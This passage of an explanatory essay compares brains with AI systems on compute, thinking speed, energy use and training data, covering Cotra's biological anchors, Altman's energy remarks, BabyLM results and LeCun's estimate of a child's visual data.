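Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He was right that Cotra's date looked too late and that better algorithms were the reason, but he was less accurate about how the improvement would happen. Alexander notes that no new kind of AI has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky's guess about where a brain-sized GPT-style network would level off is untested because nobody has trained one, but descendants of GPT-3 that are much smaller than a brain have far surpassed GPT-4. He also gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a modest advance that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he doubted they would lead anywhere. They are now common, and they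 fit into her framework as faster algorithmic progress.

### Fewer operations than outsiders thought

Companies usually keep secret how much computation they use for training. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress.

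According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the limit covers all stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less". One participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest models having used more.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would need about 3,200 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations these models used. This amount of computation is a hundred times the direct count for a lifetime as Cotra defined it, but only a hundredth of her median for the lifetime anchor and a hundred-thousandth of her median for a short horizon.

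Those medians are based on the algorithms of 2020, so which of them today's models have passed depends on how much algorithms have improved since. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, it rose by a factor of 729, and 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ with the methods of 2020. This is above the lifetime median and about 140 times below the short-horizon one. If efficiency instead rose by a factor of 1.3 a year, as Cotra assumed, the same 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶, which is well below both medians.

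A single multiplier may also be too simple. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some of the gains that seem to come from better algorithms may therefore come from bigger computers.

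Kaplan's figure doesn't mean that computing power has stopped mattering, because it counts the operations that went into a finished model and leaves out the experiments that made the training efficient. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but some pays for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress in software is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. In this model, quadrupling the computing while keeping the labour fixed would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

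AI's rapid progress on more powerful computers is good evidence for Moravec's claim that AI improves as researchers get better hardware, a claim that doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's speed. It is much weaker evidence that something special happens when a machine reaches that speed. Cheap computers passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second at about the time AI began to advance rapidly, but the models behind that advance came from data centres with thousands of times as much computing power. If reaching the brain's speed were what mattered, human-level AI could have appeared on supercomputers soon after they passed 10¹⁴ in the mid-2000s.

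### What would still count for or against the method

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so it's too early to judge her method. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the best-known Claude figure would reach her short-horizon median in about two years, or about four and a half if only the algorithms improved and training runs stayed the same size. If transformative AI appears between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOPs, measured in 2020 terms, the central anchors will have done well. If effective compute goes far beyond 10³⁴ and AI still can't do most of people's work, they will have failed even as a loose upper limit. If transformative AI arrives below 10²⁸, the anchors could still hold as an upper limit, but this would suggest that the brain was a poor guide to the amount of compute required.

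The test is fair only if someone fixes the algorithmic multiplier in advance and measures it independently. Otherwise a forecaster can adjust it afterwards until the model's result is close to whichever anchor looks best. The multiplier is also getting harder to measure. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that this loss has been falling four to ten times faster at OpenAI in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in what the models can do. Conversely, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because their later training differed.

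The horizon lengths can be tested more directly. Alexander thinks the anchor based on seconds has been ruled out, since models already handle most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But the length of a task a model can do isn't necessarily the length of the examples it needed to learn from. Language models get most of their early training by predicting one token at a time, yet they can work on a problem for hours. If training on short examples keeps carrying over to long tasks, Cotra's long horizons and the distant dates that came with them will look unnecessary.

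Regulators face a similar problem, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ and attention to what models can do. If the number of operations doesn't reliably measure ability even among one company's models, it can't precisely compare a model's ability with a brain's.

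## Is a computer faster than a brain, and does it waste more energy?

Two other popular comparisons each use only a pair of numbers, whereas forecasts like Cotra's need a long chain of estimates. All four numbers are about right, but none of them measures how much work is done. Some people conclude that AI will think millions of times faster than humans because processors tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Others conclude that AI is absurdly wasteful because a brain runs on 20 watts while an AI data centre draws many megawatts.

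### A tick is not a thought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the speed comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Neurons peak at about 200 hertz (spikes per second), while a modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz (2 billion clock ticks per second), a ratio of 10⁷. Bostrom rightly used this ratio to explain why people are slow at calculations in which each step depends on the one before, and why the brain has to do so much in parallel, a point he also supported with a version of the hundred-step argument.

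Other writers have made claims about the speed of thought itself. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers of TIME to picture a hostile AI as an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds". An article in Scientific American described a hypothetical superintelligence that thinks "a million times faster than us" and could design an advanced aeroplane in about a second. Both claims are about future machines, so evidence from today's models can't refute them, but the clock ratio doesn't support them either.

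A clock tick keeps a chip's circuits in step, and in one tick a circuit does at most a small piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A single spike from a neuron can reach thousands of synapses, so dividing one rate by the other compares two different units of work. The ratio also depends on Bostrom's use of a peak firing rate. With an average of one spike per second, the ratio would be 2 billion.

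A language model's basic step is producing one token. Epoch AI estimates that each token took GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in late 2025, between 100 and 600 billion operations. A processor that did one operation per tick at 2 gigahertz would need between 50 seconds and five minutes per token, which is far slower than a person talks. AI chips avoid this by doing hundreds of thousands of multiplications in every tick. Like the brain, they are fast largely because they do an enormous number of things at once.

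A model's layers still have to run in order. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post, adds up the delays for Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip with a clock of 1.41 gigahertz. A layer consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which apply a whole grid of weights at once. Even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one big enough to use the chip well takes about 100. A model with 100 layers and two of these larger multiplications in each needs about 20 milliseconds per token (about three quarters of a word), or 50 tokens per second. In those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron at Bostrom's peak rate could fire four times.

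### Words per minute and minutes per job

Models have since become faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a table based on measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second in June 2026. The fastest model in the table, Inception's Mercury 2, reached 1,075, partly because it works on many tokens at once. For people, *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute, and Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute for thinking in words.

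| | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | 60 |
| Person speaking | 200 |
| Person reading | 250 |
| Person thinking in words | 380 |
| GPT-5 Codex (195 tokens per second) | 8,800 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (222) | 10,000 |
| Mercury 2 (1,075) | 48,000 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash writes about 50 times as fast as people talk and 170 times as fast as a quick typist, assuming four tokens for every three words. That is a big advantage, but it is far less than a million times as fast.

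The advantage shrinks on whole tasks, because current models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour. At the speed in the table for GPT-5 Codex, a coding version of the model, generating that many tokens takes between 9 and 85 minutes. The model might finish in about a seventh of the programmer's time, or it might take somewhat longer than the programmer.

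A model that writes faster can still take longer to finish a task if it writes more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same top score to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its main set of tests, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both wrote 100 tokens per second, Astra would take four and a half minutes and Fable 13. The two quickest models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in November took 0.6 and 1.1 minutes per task, but neither was among the highest scorers. The company calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens by the writing speed, so they exclude any wait for other programs to run.

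AI models are slower still at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. Astra scored only 72.6 per cent. If it worked a million times faster than a person, it would have needed the equivalent of 76 years of non-stop human work per task to reach that score.

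### What is left of the speed claim

Computers really are enormously faster than people at some tasks. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives the example of adding up a thousand numbers, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The job suits a computer's circuits exactly, while a person has to use slow, general-purpose thinking. But this example only shows the speed of arithmetic, and a model is slower at anything that takes hundreds of billions of operations per token.

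Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more careful argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of roughly 10⁷. If it takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, a machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. In the book's online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they explain that this estimate is meant to show what is physically possible and concerns only how many steps must happen one after another.

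This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, and the allowance of 1,000 steps may well be generous. But they are wrong to say that existing hardware would be enough. Their machine would need separate circuits for every neuron and connection, all working at once, whereas a real AI chip sends billions of weights in turn through a much smaller number of multipliers. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that giving each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100 chip. By the same arithmetic, the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses would need the silicon of about 290 million H100s. The post's author objected that signals take time to cross so much silicon, and the engineer replied that optical links between many small chips would get around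 this. The engineer added that nobody builds such a machine because slower systems that share their circuits earn far more from the same silicon.

Bostrom listed copying as a separate advantage, because software can run on as many machines as its owner can afford, while a new person takes decades to raise. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's computers could run. GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. An estimate based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for hour-long programming tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million instead. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and stressed that this applied only to tasks the model could do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵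 FLOP/s per brain would have given only about 100,000 workers.

Seven million copies of an AI model can answer seven million letters at once, but they can't finish one long proof seven million times sooner if each step depends on the previous one. Counting copies makes sense for people worried about how much work AI could do in a year. The idea of a single mind living through centuries in an afternoon needs evidence about sequential speed. In 2026, AI's measured sequential speed is tens or hundreds of times human speed for writing, and often less than ten times for a whole job.

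### Twenty watts and a trillion-fold gap

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used the brain's power consumption to reassure people who feared AI. In a passage Sandberg quotes, Krauss estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity was using at the time, compared with 10 watts for the brain. Computers would have to become 10¹² times more efficient to match the brain, which would take 40 doublings, or 120 years if efficiency doubled every three years.

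Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, and that 10 terawatts could power about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second even on the average computer of the time, more than most estimates for the brain. Today, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, as Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, one H100 supplies it for 700 watts, or 35 times the usual figure for the brain's power. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s would take about 700 megawatts, less than a ten-thousandth of Krauss's figure. There is also no reason to think that a machine must be as energy-efficient as a brain before it can be as capable, as Krauss's argument requires, because a machine can draw on a power station.

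Engineers cite the same 20-watt figure to promote computer chips modelled on the brain. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) compares it with the megawatts that the largest models draw during training, finds a gap "of many orders of magnitude", and proposes brain-inspired chips to close it. *Brain-inspired computing* (2021) cites the brain's efficiency in arguing for a "master plan" to develop such technology. But the 20 watts run one trained brain that serves one person, while the megawatts train a model that may serve millions. Energy use also depends on running time, so a machine that draws a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time uses the same energy.

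Olin-Ammentorp, who works on brain-inspired computing at Argonne National Laboratory, compared energy per word instead. At 20 watts and 200 words per minute, a brain uses 6 joules per spoken word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used clearly less. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B model at 0.21 joules per token in ordinary chat, or roughly 0.3 joules per word. Cooling and other equipment might double or triple that, but the total would still be well below 6 joules.

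The human figure charges the whole brain to speech, although the brain is also seeing and keeping the heart beating. Olin-Ammentorp replies that a brain can't switch those jobs off. He also warns that the models' efficiency depends on batching, in which a chip handles many users' requests together. Reading the weights from memory costs about the same energy, *k*, however many requests share it, while each request adds a smaller amount, *m*. The energy per token with *b* requests is then

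E = m + k / b

Suppose *k*, the energy shared across a batch, is 20 joules, and *m*, the energy added for each token, is 0.1 joules. Each token then takes about 0.26 joules in a batch of 128 requests but 20.1 joules with a single request, in which case the brain uses far less energy. Larger batches use less energy per token but make each user wait longer.

A brain's 20 watts is a fair target for a battery-powered robot, which has one user and so can't spread its energy use across a batch of requests. Such robots are a better argument for brain-inspired chips than megawatt comparisons are.

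### Twenty years of food

On 20 February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered questions in New Delhi at an event held by The Indian Express. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that his host brought up a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman said the real amount was "way, way, way less", according to Business Today (2026). He then complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses "to do one inference query". Training a human also takes a lot of energy, he said, "like 20 years of life" and all the food eaten in that time.

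The complaint is fair, and the argument for brain-like chips has the same mismatch. Whether the complaint helps the case for AI depends on the energy totals. A brain at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years. A whole body at 100 watts uses about 17.5 MWh, though this is slightly too high because small children use less.

*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) gives about 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3. For training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 310,000 MWh. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of H100 chip use at up to 700 watts, assumed the chips drew three quarters of that power on average, and multiplied by about 2.4 to cover other equipment and cooling. The number of hours is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements by xAI.

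Food is also only a small part of the energy used to raise a person today. By Epoch AI's figures, the average American accounts for about 81 MWh a year, including homes, cars, factories and everything else, or about 1,620 MWh over 20 years.

| What counts as training a person for 20 years | Energy | GPT-3's training equals | Grok 4's training equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3.5 MWh | 370 people | 88,000 people |
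| Whole body | 17.5 MWh | 73 people | 18,000 people |
| All energy an average American uses | 1,620 MWh | 0.8 of a person | 190 people |

If we set one model against one person, Altman's comparison fails even when we count the person's food. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as feeding a town of 18,000 people from birth to age 20. The last row is more favorable to AI, partly because it counts fuel for the person but electricity for the model, and a power station burns two or three times as much fuel energy as it delivers in electricity.

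But one trained model serves many users. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 had that many users, each user's share of the training energy would be 310 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a brain for about 15 hours. Ostrovsky adds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. If the total energy is ten times as large, each user's share rises to 3.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about six and a half days.

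The energy a person uses growing up should be divided in the same way. If a doctor sees 50,000 patients in a career, the 17.5 MWh adds 350 Wh to each consultation. Dividing a model's training energy among its users while assigning the energy of the doctor's whole childhood to a single patient repeats Altman's "unfair" comparison in reverse.

Altman went further and included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026) objected that AI then has to include them too, since people invented the computers and wrote the text that models learn from. If each of them ate for 20 years, their food would total about 1.8 trillion MWh. Adding this to both sides makes the totals for Grok 4 and a 20-year-old equal to within one part in five million, so the comparison can't favour either.

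### How long would a person take?

Despite the attention to food, Altman's conclusion was about energy use after training. He said AI had "probably" already caught up with people on the energy needed to answer a question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports this claim alongside a figure Altman published in June 2025, 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query.

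Independent estimates for short exchanges are close to that. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) calculates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large, well-run systems. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply to a 100-word message uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Harder tasks use more energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* measured 2,192 joules (0.6 Wh) per response when Qwen 3 32B worked on problems that needed reasoning, compared with 95 joules in chat. Agents, which call a model repeatedly as they work, use much more. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and each prompt used about 150 Wh, with a range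 of 60 to 290. He knew the exact number of tokens but had to estimate the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it.

If charging a phone takes about 12 Wh, Altman's query uses a thirty-fifth of a charge, and one of Hausfather's prompts uses about 12 charges. Altman was right about a typical chat message, but the figure he dismissed would be too low for heavy use of agents.

Dividing each energy figure by the power draw of a brain or a body gives a break-even time. If a person would need longer than that to do equally good work, the AI uses less energy.

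| Use of AI | Energy | Break-even, brain at 20 W | Break-even, body at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Chat message with a share of development (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | 1 minute 48 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Agent prompt (Skeptical Science) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Typing a 300-word letter takes a person at least five minutes, so a chatbot uses less energy for the task whether we count the person's whole body or only the brain. A chatbot saves no energy by naming the capital of France, since a person who knows the answer needs only a second or two. An agent that uses 150 Wh to do four hours' worth of programming uses less energy than the programmer's body would in that time, but more than the brain alone would. The AI's total should also include the energy the programmer uses while checking the result.

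### Which boundary for which question?

To compare how efficiently a trained model and a trained person do a task, one should measure the energy each uses per task and leave out training for both. A comparison of the energy needed to create a skilled model and a skilled worker should include the model's full development programme and the worker's upbringing, each spread over all the work it makes possible.

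Neither sum shows whether AI is bad for the climate. A person keeps eating and breathing while a chatbot writes the letter, and people don't have fewer children because a model can summarise reports. AI's electricity use is therefore additional, and its effect on the climate depends on the total and on how power companies generate it. Ostrovsky estimates that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, less than the 160 or so used by 8 billion brains, and a few per cent of American electricity. But data centres' demand has been roughly doubling every year, while the number of brains grows by about 1 per cent. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that total consumption could more than double if a tenth of all requests needed long reasoning.

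## Does a child learn from less data than a language model?

Altman compared a model with a growing child by the energy that goes into each. Other people compare them by data, and critics have used opposite results against the models. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model trains on, and some critics conclude that the models don't really learn. LeCun, who counts data differently, calculates that a four-year-old has taken in more than the largest language models, and he also concludes that the models lack something important.

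### Millions of words against trillions

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put rough bounds on the number of words a child hears. A child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, while a child in a home with little speech may hear a tenth of that. Someone who goes on to read two or three books a week could reach 400 million words by the age of 20.

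Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. At three words for every four tokens, that is about 1 trillion words for Chinchilla and 27 trillion for Qwen3.

| Person | Words heard or read | Chinchilla's text is larger by | Qwen3's text is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, quiet home | 6 million | 175,000 times | 4.5 million times |
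| Five-year-old, talkative home | 60 million | 17,500 times | 450,000 times |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 2,600 times | 68,000 times |

In 2023 Frank estimated that language models learn from three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more data than children do. Frank (2025), a talk abstract titled *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, gave a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes six. The gap has grown because companies keep adding text to the training data. The estimates for children are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

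A parent writing in Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately overestimates how much language a child hears. At 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a child would hear 105 million words in four years. The writer calls this estimate "ludicrously high", but it is still tiny beside a model's training text. The writer concludes that a general AI would learn more efficiently than language models do. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that today's AI can start "very dumb" and become "very smart", and that this is "nothing like human learning".

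Tenenbaum may well be right that children and language models learn differently, but that doesn't mean only one of them learns. Someone who needs 500 driving lessons has still learned to drive. Testing a model on material that wasn't in its training text can show whether it has only memorised that text, and the number of words it was trained on has no bearing on the result.

The large ratios also compare learners with very different abilities. Qwen3 can write working programs and answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, which a five-year-old is not expected to do. A fairer test would train a model on about as many words as a child encounters and measure how much it learns.

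### Training on a child's ration

In the BabyLM challenge, teams train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Researchers from universities and companies have run the contest every year since 2023. Teams may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and since 2025 they may go over the data no more than ten times. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of transcribed conversations with young children, along with children's books, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia.

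The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that the best BabyLM model they reviewed got 81 per cent right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. People get about 90 per cent. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some contest models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. On simple choices of this kind, then, a model trained on a child-sized amount of text can score nearly as well as people.

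It doesn't go nearly as far on other tests. The 2026 scores in the table come from three papers. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best grammar score in the larger category as of May, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the best score on world knowledge. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the smaller category as of 8 September.

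| Test | Training words | Score by guessing | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 100 million | 50 | 80.75 (best) |
| The same | 10 million | 50 | 67–73 |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 100 million | 50 | 59.54 (best) |
| Everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA) | 10 million | 37.5 | 36–41 |

The top entry in the smaller category came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that carried out the research itself. The entry's overall score of 42.25 is an average of nine very different measures, not the percentage of English it understands. The best grammar score is lower than the 86 per cent from earlier years, probably in part because teams could previously repeat the data as often as they liked.

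Bazin and colleagues estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five. Several studies find that children process grammar much as adults do by then. Small language models still fail at some of this grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front and leaves the first in place. When trained on less than 100 million words, models with the GPT-2 design did hardly better than chance on questions of this sort, whatever text they were trained on.

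This is much better evidence of a gap than the trillions in the first table, because the people and the models get similar amounts of language. If anything, the rules favour the models, which can go over the same text ten times. The comparison is still inexact, because the human scores come from adults, and the models have only text, while a child also has eyes, hands and parents who respond.

### The four-year-old's eyes

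LeCun's calculation starts from that difference. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of it:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
2. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain, which makes 2 million for both.
3. At 10 bytes per second per fibre, the eyes have sent the brain about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
4. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

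LeCun rounded the child's total to 10¹⁵ and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest models. He inferred that text contains too little information for learning how the world works.

The weakest number is the 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that an optic nerve can carry at most about 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 bytes per second per fibre, and only when something very stimulating is in view. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from guinea pig retinas to about 10 megabits per second for a human eye, or just over 1 byte per second per fibre. LeCun's own figures have since come down. In the version reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child and the internet's text each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, whereas his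 earlier figures put the child ahead by 50 to 1.

Much of the data a child receives is also redundant. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing new. LeCun's answer is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because it works by predicting missing parts of the input from the rest. He has a point, since a stream with no redundancy would contain nothing to predict. But a byte count doesn't distinguish patterns worth learning from repeated views of the same wall. LeCun's own JEPA design ignores visual detail that it can't predict, so he presumably doesn't think every byte is useful either.

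### What blind children learn without those bytes

A child born blind gets almost none of the data that LeCun counted. Hearing can't make up the difference, because the nerves from the two ears have only about 60,000 fibres in total, though touch adds more data. If learning to talk depended on the sheer quantity of sensory data, blind children should be far behind sighted children.

Blind children are somewhat behind at first. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared 40 children blind from birth with 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children's spoken vocabulary lagged by about half a year on average. A review, *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, reports no significant trouble with sentence structure in children whose blindness originates in the eyes, although they start using pronouns late and often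 swap "I" and "you". Blind adults are fluent, as *Comparing language input in the homes of blind and sighted children* (Campbell, Righter and colleagues, 2023) points out. Extra speech from parents does not seem to explain how blind children catch up. The same group's *Comparing language input in homes of blind and sighted children* (2025) used home recordings of 15 blind and 15 sighted children and found similar amounts of speech in the two sets of homes.

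Blind children can learn a language from a few tens of millions of words without nearly all of the visual data LeCun counts. This seriously weakens the argument that his calculation explains why children need fewer words than language models. It does less damage to LeCun's own argument, which was mainly about understanding the physical world, because blind children learn about that by touching things and moving around.

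Sight may still make some words easier to learn. Scientific American describes a simple model that learned to match words to images from 61 hours of naturalistic footage and sound, about 0.4 per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours. But pictures haven't helped yet in BabyLM. Charpentier and colleagues report that no team beat the organisers' own picture-and-text models in 2024, and that the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. The organisers think this may be partly because of how they supplied the images.

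### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister use a very different measure of what people take in. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit of information, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. Memory champions who memorise a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reach about 18 bits per second. Across many tasks the rate stays near 10, although the senses gather about a billion bits per second.

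Over 16,000 waking hours, 10 bits per second comes to about 72 megabytes, and LeCun's comparison turns upside down.

| What counts as the child's data by age four | Bytes | Compared with 10¹³ tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the eyes' cone cells, before the retina compresses it | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,150 times as much |
| Optic nerves at 10 bytes per second per fibre | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
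| Optic nerves at 1 byte per second per fibre | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 times as much |
| Words heard in a talkative home | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1/160,000 |
| 10 bits per second | 7.2 × 10⁷ | 1/280,000 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low to be a measure of learning. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits include only differences that change the outcome of a task, so typing the same letter slightly harder adds nothing. But a child learning to hold an egg must learn how hard to press. The total would also be only one bit for every 280,000 synapses in the neocortex, which seems surprisingly little.

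Zheng and Meister doubt that people absorb much more information than they notice. They discuss an experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes encountered edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This argument is plausible for a general statistic such as the angle of edges, but less so for everything a child learns by looking, such as what hundreds of people and objects look like from any side.

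Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Depending on the row, a child learns from anywhere between a thousand times more data than a language model and several hundred thousand times less. The claim that a child learns from less data is only clearly true when the data are words.

### Does evolution count as training?

A language model starts with random weights, but evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Frank lists this first among the possible reasons children need less data. Some psychologists think that infants are born with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events. On this view, a child's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution and is longer than the model's.

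The usual reply is that the genome is too small to pass on a trained network. Anthony Zador gave the arithmetic in the 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even GPT-3's weights, at 2 bytes each, would fill more than 450 genomes.

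This rules out the idea that babies inherit something like a finished set of weights, but evolution could still contribute a great deal, as Zador argued. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador concluded that the genome must hold compact rules for wiring a brain, and a short rule can save an enormous amount of learning. In a convolutional network, for example, a short instruction to reuse weights across a picture means the network doesn't have to learn to detect the same edge separately at every position.

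Evolution therefore looks more like designing the network and its learning method than like training on a huge text. Engineers designed language models through decades of experiments, and nobody adds those to the token count. Anyone who counts evolution as part of the child's data should also count those experiments as part of the model's, and there is no sensible way to express either in tokens. An inherited head start may well explain why children need so few words, but it doesn't increase the number of words they learn from.

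### The student and the trained model

Hinton, who had already argued that trained models learn new things quickly, thinks most people compare the wrong learners. On a 2023 panel at MIT, transcribed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, he said that people used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network can learn from a little data. When the undergraduate and a trained large language model are given a new task, he said, there is "not nearly so much difference". Both can learn from a few examples because both have already learned a great deal.

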